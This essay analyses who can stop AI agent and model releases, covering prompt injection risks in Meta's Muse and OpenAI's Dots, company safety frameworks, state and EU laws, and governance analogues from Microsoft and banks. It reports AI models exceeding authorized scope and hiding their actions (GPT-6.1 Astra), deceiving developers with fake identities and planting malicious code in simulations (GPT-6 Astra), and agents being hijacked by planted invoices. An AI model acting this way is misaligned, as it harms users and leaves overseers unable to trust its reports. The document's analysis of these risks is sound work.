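mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a post by a security blogger, took issue with the defenses themselves. OpenAI had announced a training method about 18 months earlier that was supposed to stop most such attacks, and in the blogger's view it had made no difference to attackers. He called training a model not to follow instructions "mostly wasted effort" and wanted more engineering around it. That judgment looks too harsh now, given how far success rates have fallen in newer models. He was right that engineering could do more without waiting for a better model, and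 both of the personal agents released in 2026 relied on it heavily.

### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, with much more detail about security than OpenAI had offered on Atlas's first day. Sheasha, an engineer and vice president in the division that made the product, provided that detail in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). The subject was prominent enough to make the Associated Press's headline, *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026).

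His team assumed that someone might be attacking the agent at any time and tried to limit the damage. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. The agent is isolated within that machine and never receives the user's real passwords. Everything it exchanges with the outside world goes through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which it can't override, and separate models check what the agent's main model receives and produces for prompt injection. An attacker who hijacks a Muse should therefore find it hard to steal a password, but might still do harm through an account the user has connected if Sentinel misclassifies the action as normal.

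Meta staged the release, but mostly inside the company. Employees had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha admits that handing over their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned." Meta also paid invited researchers to look for flaws. On launch day it opened that program to everyone, offering up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Forty-three days after launch, on October 21, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts.

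Meta found at least one serious flaw in Muse very late. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. The checks arguably worked, since Meta fixed the flaw before any customer could exploit it. But a last-minute repair leaves little time to look for related flaws, and a team with the authority to delay the launch might have wanted another week. It isn't known whether anyone asked for a delay. Two weeks after the launch, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another vulnerability, which Meta knew about but had not yet patched.

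Meta scaled back part of Muse after release. It had tried using human contractors to handle calls for the agent, but rolled back the experiment when employees raised privacy concerns, according to TechSpot. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees worried that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Meta replied that these were isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). With 10 million accounts, even a rare fault can affect thousands of people. The posts show that employees could object after launch, and management acted on their concerns about the contractors.

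Meta had allowed Muse to shop on Amazon's site, but Amazon then blocked it, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon may have commercial reasons as well as security ones. A large website can limit what an agent does even if it has no say in whether the agent launches.

### OpenAI's Dots

Altman announced Dots himself in a keynote on September 29, 2026 (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it was one of more than 20 products OpenAI launched that day. Jain said OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before because it had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

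OpenAI placed fairly strict limits on Dots. When a Dot researches ways to help without being asked, it has only read-only tools, so it can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. This limit is sensible because an agent doing unprompted research is likely to read a lot of material from strangers with nobody watching. If something it reads leads it to attempt an action, the action has to pass a separate check. Users must approve purchases and make any password changes themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules, which let users set preferences for what a Dot may do.

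OpenAI released its Dots agents in stages, by subscription plan. They were first available on the Pro plan, which costs at least $100 a month, and on one business plan. OpenAI then tested them with selected subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan in November and opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

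This looks like Anthropic's pilot, but OpenAI gave different reasons. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, had asked Altman why only Pro subscribers got Dots at first. He replied that Dots needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. Forlini reports that OpenAI expanded access once its models had become more efficient, and that it had worked with Pro users to make Dots "even more reliable." Reliability may include security, but OpenAI talked most about computing power, so the slow start seems to have limited the number of people exposed to prompt injection largely as a side effect.

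As OpenAI made the agents available to more people, it also let them do more. By December, Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager, and American Plus subscribers could approve purchases through a new payment feature. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which would be convenient for users but would also make it easier for attackers to send Dots malicious messages.

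In September, organizations on the Enterprise plan got Dots only if an administrator turned them on. In December, OpenAI announced that Dots were now enabled by default on that plan, so organizations whose administrators did nothing now have them. Administrators can presumably still turn them off, but many will probably leave the default alone.

The underlying models changed too. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models than GPT-6 Astra, the only one Dots had used at launch. Evidence from the first stage of a release may not apply to a different model. Clinton gives an example involving an agent that Anthropic uses to respond to technical emergencies. In November 2025, his team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. For the first time, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human had arrived and, on its own initiative, asked another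 agent to write the repair. No harm followed, because a person still had to review the code. Clinton concludes that limits should not depend on what people believe today's model cannot do. Changing the model therefore also deserves some of the scrutiny of a launch.

### Shaping a release, or blocking it

All four products launched, and there is no public evidence that a security team tried to stop any of them. The products' restrictions don't show that a security team had the power to impose conditions, since a product team may add a confirmation step because its customers want one. The Muse team apparently designed many of the product's limits itself.

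Conditions can still prevent a great deal of harm. A payment limit that works protects a user more than a security team with a veto it never uses. But conditions are easy to loosen later, and loosening them attracts much less attention than overruling a refusal. Dots, for example, became a default on Enterprise without anyone having to be overruled. Some conditions also depend on the user's attention. Watch mode does, while Muse's cell and the read-only tools in Dots work even if the model is fooled and the user isn't watching.

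Staged release is somewhere between setting conditions and refusing. For three months, Anthropic's pilot in effect refused everyone outside the group of testers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that assessing models before and after deployment gives a deeper understanding of hazards in real use. This is a good argument for small stages, because some mistakes are hard to predict in a laboratory. It is weaker for large stages, because the mistakes also harm some people who never joined the experiment, such as friends whose messages are in a user's inbox.

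Releasing an agent in stages protects people only if a bad result at one stage would stop the next. Anthropic at least said that security results played a part in its staged release of the Chrome agent. OpenAI's publications don't make clear whether Plus subscribers would have had to wait for Dots if it had been cheap to run but easy to hijack.

### Does refusal make things worse?

Clinton argues that when a security chief refuses to approve an agent, employees often connect one anyway, and the company then has no record of what it does and usually no way to turn it off. He also warns that approval without controls leads to incidents, so he advises letting a small group use the agent, watching the data and then expanding.

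Whether he is right depends on how many people would ignore the refusal. Let u be the share of employees who would use an unapproved agent and R the expected harm from each of them. Let a be the share who would use an approved agent and r the harm from each of those. Approval causes less harm than refusal if

a × r < u × R.

Suppose 60% of employees would use an approved agent and 10% would break a ban. Approval reduces harm only if the controls cut each user's risk by more than a factor of six. If 40% would break the ban, the controls need to cut it by more than a factor of only 1.5. This leaves out the benefits of using the agent, which also favor approval. Clinton gives no figures for how common unapproved use is. His claim is plausible for offices where everyone already has a favorite AI tool, but he works for a company that sells agents, and he uses its products as examples of good controls.

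His best example, the emergency-response agent, is an easy case because it read only Anthropic's own logs and internal messages, so an outsider had almost no way to plant instructions. By his four questions, Dots and Muse are much riskier, because they read email from strangers and can send messages and start purchases. He calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, since a hijacked agent then can't send data to an attacker. A company can draw up such a list for its invoice agent, but it would do little for a personal agent that has to search the open web for apartments.

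The argument also changes when a vendor makes it, because a vendor, unlike an employer, decides whether the agent goes on the market. If OpenAI had refused to launch Atlas, some users would have gone to a rival such as Perplexity's Comet browser, which had security flaws of its own, but others would have waited or gone without. Launching also creates some of the unapproved use that Clinton's readers then have to manage, because it gives employees another product to connect secretly.

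The opposing argument is that nobody should give an agent broad access while hijacking remains unsolved. Willison came close to this position when Atlas launched. He found the risks of browser agents "insurmountably high" and would not use one until security researchers had attacked them thoroughly. He was explaining his own choice rather than calling for a ban, but his reasoning extends to vendors. Most customers know less about prompt injection than he does and can't inspect the defenses, so their consent means little if the people who built the product call the problem unsolved.

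Taken literally, this would rule out almost every useful agent, perhaps permanently. Banks and email providers also operate despite fraud they can't eliminate. The damage a successful attack can do matters more, and on that point Clinton is closer to the skeptics than his title suggests. For a personal agent that handles email and reads web search results, he recommends letting it write drafts but never send them without human review. If a company most fears that an agent will delete its main database, he would remove the agent's ability to delete.

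That approves the product but withholds one power, much as Anthropic did with financial sites. It addresses most of the worry about unapproved use, because employees with a useful agent have less reason to look for another. It also addresses much of the worry about hijacking, because an agent that can't send money can't be tricked into sending it. Withholding a power is harder when people buy the agent for that power. Someone who wants their bills paid will not be satisfied with a draft, and a vendor that allows only drafts may lose that customer to one that allows payments.

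## Who can stop a model release at an AI company

Under OpenAI's public rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Safety staff advise him, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have also put release decisions near the top of the company, though they divide the authority differently.

Most of the evidence is rules that the companies wrote for themselves. These show who has formal authority but are a poor guide to how a real disagreement would end. News coverage describes a few actual decisions, mostly as executives explained them afterwards.

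### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Before a release, staff test what the model can do and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the model is dangerous enough, the group also gets a report on its safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

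OpenAI's chief executive or his designee makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. He can also act without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'" The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, so a member who objects too often may not get another term.

Under the four grades of authority, the Safety Advisory Group has only the right to be consulted, and even that right is insecure. It can recommend a condition or a delay, but neither takes effect unless the chief executive agrees. The only decision the group makes itself is whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This matters because a model outside the framework skips the whole procedure. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI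 Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The board has more power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives its Safety and Security Committee, "along with the full board," the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the board may also reverse a decision and order a different course, which amounts to the power to refuse a release. It is less clear that the committee could delay a release by itself, because the framework lets it review decisions and demand reports but leaves reversals to the board.

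The committee is at least somewhat independent of the people it oversees. The four members OpenAI named in 2024 were a Carnegie Mellon professor, the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. But OpenAI's leaders brief them on safety tests, so the members get much of their information from the people whose decisions they are checking. Regular contact with the safety teams should help, and so should a rule that lets employees request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

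The larger weakness may be that the framework sets no waiting period in which the board could intervene before a launch. If the advisory group found a model's safeguards too weak on Monday, the chief executive could still launch it on Tuesday. The board could order a withdrawal on Friday, but an agent may have done irreversible damage by then.

### Hijacking is not a reason to block a release by itself

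OpenAI's mandatory blocks cover three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

The framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from the bill-paying agent falls far short of that. If planted invoices cost each victim $500, it would take 400 million victims to reach $200 billion. OpenAI adds a category to its mandatory list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Hijacked payments arguably meet every criterion except severity. A security team could therefore show that an agent pays strangers in half of its tests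 and still have no grounds under this framework to stop the launch.

Hijacking and unauthorized action count as routes to a catastrophe because a model that is very good at hacking could do enormous damage if it escaped its controls, whether its own aims had gone wrong or an outsider had subverted it. Before using such a model widely inside the company, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, its term for a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI might show that the model reliably follows instructions, or that its environment leaves it no way to do harm. A bad result on unauthorized action could therefore block a model with strong hacking skills, but the rule would not apply to a weaker model that disobeyed in the same way.

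In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy California and EU law. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If each victim lost $500, it would take 2 million victims to reach $1 billion, which is conceivable if one planted text reached most users of a popular agent. The document also covers loss of control, including conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. The agent that spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet in June seems close to that description.

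OpenAI bases its loss-of-control tiers on how capable a model is and how well it can evade oversight, not on how often it oversteps. The company calls most of these tiers "exploratory." An agent that openly renews a storage plan without asking doesn't fit any of them. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company itself decides what is acceptable.

### A mandatory rule in use

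OpenAI first put its rules for Critical models into practice in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It expanded testing, slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given, and said that release would require stronger safeguards. The rules delayed the release and set conditions for it, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September.

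The 2025 text is stricter in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described a slowdown and a partial pause. That would comply if the standard already existed, but the company had also expected to update the framework before any model got this far. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the rules on August 18, eleven days after the Astra warning. The new monitoring was more than a token measure, since it adds about 20% in computing overhead.

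OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes the broader complaint that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." The Astra episode suggests this is a little too harsh, because the framework did change what OpenAI did, even though the company kept control over how much.

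### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

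Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Ray adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back. A bill-paying agent with both faults might renew the storage plan without authorization and then leave the payment out of its summary.

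The two faults make each other worse. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks and hides half of those cases, so that 1% of all tasks contain a violation the user doesn't hear about. If a new version oversteps in 3% of tasks and hides 80% of the cases, the figure is 2.4%. The rate of overstepping has risen by half, but hidden violations have more than doubled. (OpenAI's actual rates may be quite different.)

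It is not clear who decided to shelve the model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the outcome. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or his designee. Nothing public shows what would have happened if Altman had disagreed with his researchers.

It's also unclear which rule applied. GPT-6.1 Astra was a successor to a model that OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattacks. It may well have had the same rating, in which case the framework would have required safeguards against misalignment. Or OpenAI may have been keeping the promise it made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. If the first explanation is right, the model's disobedience was a reason to block it only because it was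 also good at hacking, and a less capable agent with the same faults could still go on sale.

OpenAI's refusal to release this model only delayed the project. The company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and 50 days after the announcement the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't stop employees from using it. Jain said OpenAI also wanted development inside the company to be safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

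### Should a private company make this decision?

Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that it was OpenAI's to make. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had been slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. More fundamentally, he thinks any developer has strong financial reasons to release its best model. After the news, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and competitors might use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

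Jackson mostly rejects the suspicion that the shelving was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful, because many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers and investors had been reacting badly to safety news. The timing also makes a stunt less likely, since OpenAI's annual developer event was the next day.

A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI shelved the model for doing worse than GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale and had serious faults of its own. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It made fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into public software projects. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behavior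 concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

Jackson's complaint applies to a company approving a model it should have refused, not to a company refusing to sell its own product. Giving a government the power to refuse releases would address that, but the government would need expert testers and a deadline, or it could delay safer models too. Regulators could also abuse the power, as X accuses the FTC of doing with its privacy order. OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In a policy statement, it called for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop." That would give every developer the same rules, but the statement does not include a call for a regulator that approves each release.

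### What happened to the Preparedness team

The quality of the advisory group's advice is limited by the tests it sees. For years, OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and worked out how to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the move as part of a restructuring.

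An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to The Next Web on August 18, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and that the two accounts agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. They all report to Jain, who inherited responsibility for the work. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Whether this arrangement still counts as a team depends on how one defines the word.

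The change was also less sudden than it appeared in headlines. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was already spread over several teams, with governance consolidated under the Safety Advisory Group. The post of Head of Preparedness still formally existed in May 2026, when the Frontier Governance Framework listed it among the posts that can propose changes to the framework.

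According to CTech, OpenAI president Greg Brockman defends the new arrangement, and the company says it integrates safety more deeply into development. That could help if specialists hear about problems earlier. Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. A cyber team might accept a model's hacking skills because it assumes the model is obedient, while another team knows that it isn't. Jain could connect the two findings, but then a lot would depend on one executive.

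OpenAI's safety executives have not stayed long. The company moved Aleksander Mądry out of the top preparedness job in July 2024, and his successor had left it by April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, have left too. One anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If this opinion is right, OpenAI took a good deal of authority away from its safety staff by reassigning him, without changing its rules.

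The departures continued after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports (2026). Shelving Astra supports the claim that it slows down. Robinson was still well placed to know how OpenAI treated inconvenient findings, but his resignation doesn't establish that executives overrode any particular objection. An employee can resign in protest only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

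### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The other developers have frameworks similar to OpenAI's. The table describes the three companies' frameworks that were public in 2025 and Microsoft's draft code of September 2026. The three companies may have revised their frameworks since 2025.

| Document | Who decides on a release | What can trigger a mandatory block | Hijacking and unauthorized action |
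|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Count only as a route to severe harm |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | Count mainly as misalignment in very capable models |
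| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Count if a model could undermine human control |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Senior executives or their delegates | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Count mainly through autonomy |
| Microsoft, draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct | Does not assign release decisions | None | Central, as rules for the model's behavior |

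All four companies' frameworks require blocking a release only for catastrophic capabilities, so a high rate of successful prompt injection is not enough to block an ordinary agent under any of them. A security team that wants to stop such an agent has to rely on the company's normal product review, which outsiders know very little about.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board before going ahead. This formally gave the officer something closer to a power to refuse than anything OpenAI gives its advisory group. The check is weaker if the two people have the same interests, and in 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

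The February 2025 version of Google's framework listed the company's Trust & Safety Compliance Council among several bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability. People from platform trust and safety may therefore have a role in decisions about frontier models, although the framework doesn't specify which council acts in a given case.

Microsoft's draft code is the only document in the table that is mainly about agents doing what they shouldn't. It ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model that followed the code perfectly would not have GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. But the code is written for models, and doesn't require anyone at Microsoft to hold back a model that breaks it.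 Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### Anthropic's pauses

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went beyond any mandatory rule in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

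The release pause is conditional, and Anthropic decides when it has met the condition. The stated reason for the pause is misuse, so the better filters may do little to protect a customer whose agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in an invoice.

The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile because Amodei's stated aim was to have better security in place before training starts, and engineers can do a lot in six weeks.

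Amodei announced the pauses 11 days after Anthropic went public. Most chief executives would find it hard to tell new investors that they were holding back the product, but Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control. Fortune reported from the company's filing that a trust elects a majority of the board and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees may not directly hold company stock. This structure protects Amodei from shareholders who object when he slows down, but it would also protect him from shareholders who wanted him to be more careful.

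### Outsiders who can look

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a comparable program with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organizations are to assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, following agreed procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

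Embedded assessors can publicize problems with a release but cannot stop it. OpenAI can also redact confidential material from their reports and ask them to delay publication. A report published a month after launch may embarrass the company and improve the next model, but customers will already be using the current one. The assessors probably have the most influence before launch, when an executive who is thinking of ignoring a warning has to consider that METR has read it.

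### Laws that expose, and one that can restrict

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. No official approves a model before release. But developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so the state could seek a penalty if OpenAI knowingly broke its commitment not to deploy an unacceptably risky model. OpenAI can still amend its framework, as long as it publishes its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The law and OpenAI's framework also set the same threshold for a catastrophe, and most hijackings would fall far below it.

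New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* in The Paypers (2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and courts would have judged the company's decision. The duties The Paypers lists are to publish and report, so the act now works mainly by making companies disclose information.

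Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor could discover that a company had released a model against its own rules. But because companies release several models between annual audits, the discovery would usually come too late to affect that model.

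The European Union comes closest to being able to stop a release. Developers voluntarily sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They commit to assess serious risks, decide whether these are acceptable, and report on each covered model, so the code itself mostly informs the regulator about risks. OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these commitments, and reviews at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

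The act behind the code goes further and gives a body outside the company the power to end a release. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Developers don't need permission to launch, so the Commission would normally act after a model was on sale, and only within the EU.

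## Which organizational features go with power to stop a launch

Twitter's employees could only argue against Spaces, while Meta's reviewers could once hold a feature until its team had answered their questions. Seven features of an organization might explain such differences, and each can be put as a claim that evidence could contradict:

- Reporting line: a safety team delays or refuses more launches if its head reports to someone outside the product organization.
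- Legal duty: a team has more power over risks that a law or order requires the company to review.
- Written threshold: a bad test result stops more launches if the company set the limit before testing.
- Approval by default: reviewers have more power if a product can't ship until they sign off than if it ships unless they object.
- Engineers: a team with its own engineers gets more safety changes into products than one that has to borrow them.
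- Recorded overrides: executives overrule reviewers less often if they have to put their reasons in writing.
- Recent incident: a team wins more arguments in the months after a public failure.

Nobody seems to have tested these claims on a large sample of technology launches. But software security departments, banks, corporate privacy offices and AI ethics teams also employ people to object to their colleagues' plans, and there is some research on how well that works.

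### No release without approval

Microsoft has published an unusually clear approval rule. Before shipping, a product must complete a Final Security Review performed by the central security team, according to O'Reilly's *Stage 9*, a book chapter on the procedure. The review comes near the end of the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps for building software. *Microsoft Broadens Secure Software Development Initiative* (Mackie, 2024) traces the lifecycle, which began in 2004, to Trustworthy Computing, a company-wide security effort Microsoft started in 2002.

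According to Microsoft's 2012 guide *Phase 5*, the product team schedules the review four to six weeks before release. A security advisor checks the attacks the team has planned for, the results of its security tools, and any flaws it has decided not to fix. The team can ask for an exception to a requirement, which the advisor may grant if the risk is tolerable. If they can't agree, the advisor "cannot approve the project, and the project cannot be released." The team must then fix what it can or appeal to senior management. The team and the advisor write the appeal together, and it typically goes to the executive in charge of the business unit and the one responsible for security and privacy.

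The advisor can therefore delay a release, and executives can override the advisor. Microsoft's rule matters most in disputes that nobody wants to take to an executive. The advisor wins those disputes because the product can't ship without a signature, whereas the product team would win them if products shipped unless a manager stopped them.

Microsoft's guide also tells teams to log exceptions and correct them in the next release. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* adds that each exception needs a reason, a repair plan and an expiration date, and that its severity determines which level of management must review it. The expiration date is a good idea because someone has to defend the exception again after the launch, when there is less pressure to approve it.

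None of this shows how often advisors blocked a product or executives overruled them. The 2012 guide warns that it isn't the exact process Microsoft follows. It requires test versions, such as betas, to meet the privacy requirements before public release, but lets the final security review wait until the final release. AI companies often launch agents as previews, as OpenAI did with agent mode in Atlas. A company that followed the guide literally could put a preview on millions of computers before the final security review.

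On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that periodically saves a picture of the user's screen so that the user can search for things seen earlier. New computers were supposed to come with a preview of it on June 18, but many people considered it unsafe. After a backlash, Microsoft said on June 7 that Recall would be off by default, and on June 13 it postponed the general release, as SecurityWeek reported. Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished software.

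Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) attributes the delay to security and the wish for more feedback. It doesn't identify who made the decision or what internal reviewers had said. ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* quotes Pavan Davaluri, the executive for Windows and devices, so the public explanation came from the product side. The reviewers may have approved the original design, objected and been overruled, or not finished their work because Recall was a preview. In any case, Microsoft had 20 years of written procedure and still announced that design with a launch date. It changed course within 24 days, after outsiders complained.

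### A risk officer's rank

Bank traders can earn large bonuses from risky bets, and banks employ risk managers to restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study published in its final form in 2013, examined 72 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). Together these held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, mostly from its public filings, on six items:

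- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

A single index combines the items using principal component analysis, which weights them to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. The index uses rank, pay and board attention as signs of power, but it doesn't record whether a risk officer ever stopped a trade.

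The study's main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, equivalent to a fall from the mean of 4.7% to about 4.1%. Comparing banks with each other showed a smaller difference, about 5%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 11% lower tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans.

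These effects are modest. During the crisis, banks with higher earlier scores had lower tail risk, even without adjusting for other differences between banks. Over the whole period, however, the raw correlation between the index and tail risk was close to zero (−0.03), partly because big banks had both higher scores and higher risk. Some individual banks also didn't fit the pattern. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, did have a low pre-crisis score of 0.48. But Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67, and was close to failure when Wells Fargo agreed to buy it in 2008.

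Creating the post of chief risk officer doesn't seem to achieve much by itself. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did in 2008, during the worst banking crisis in decades.

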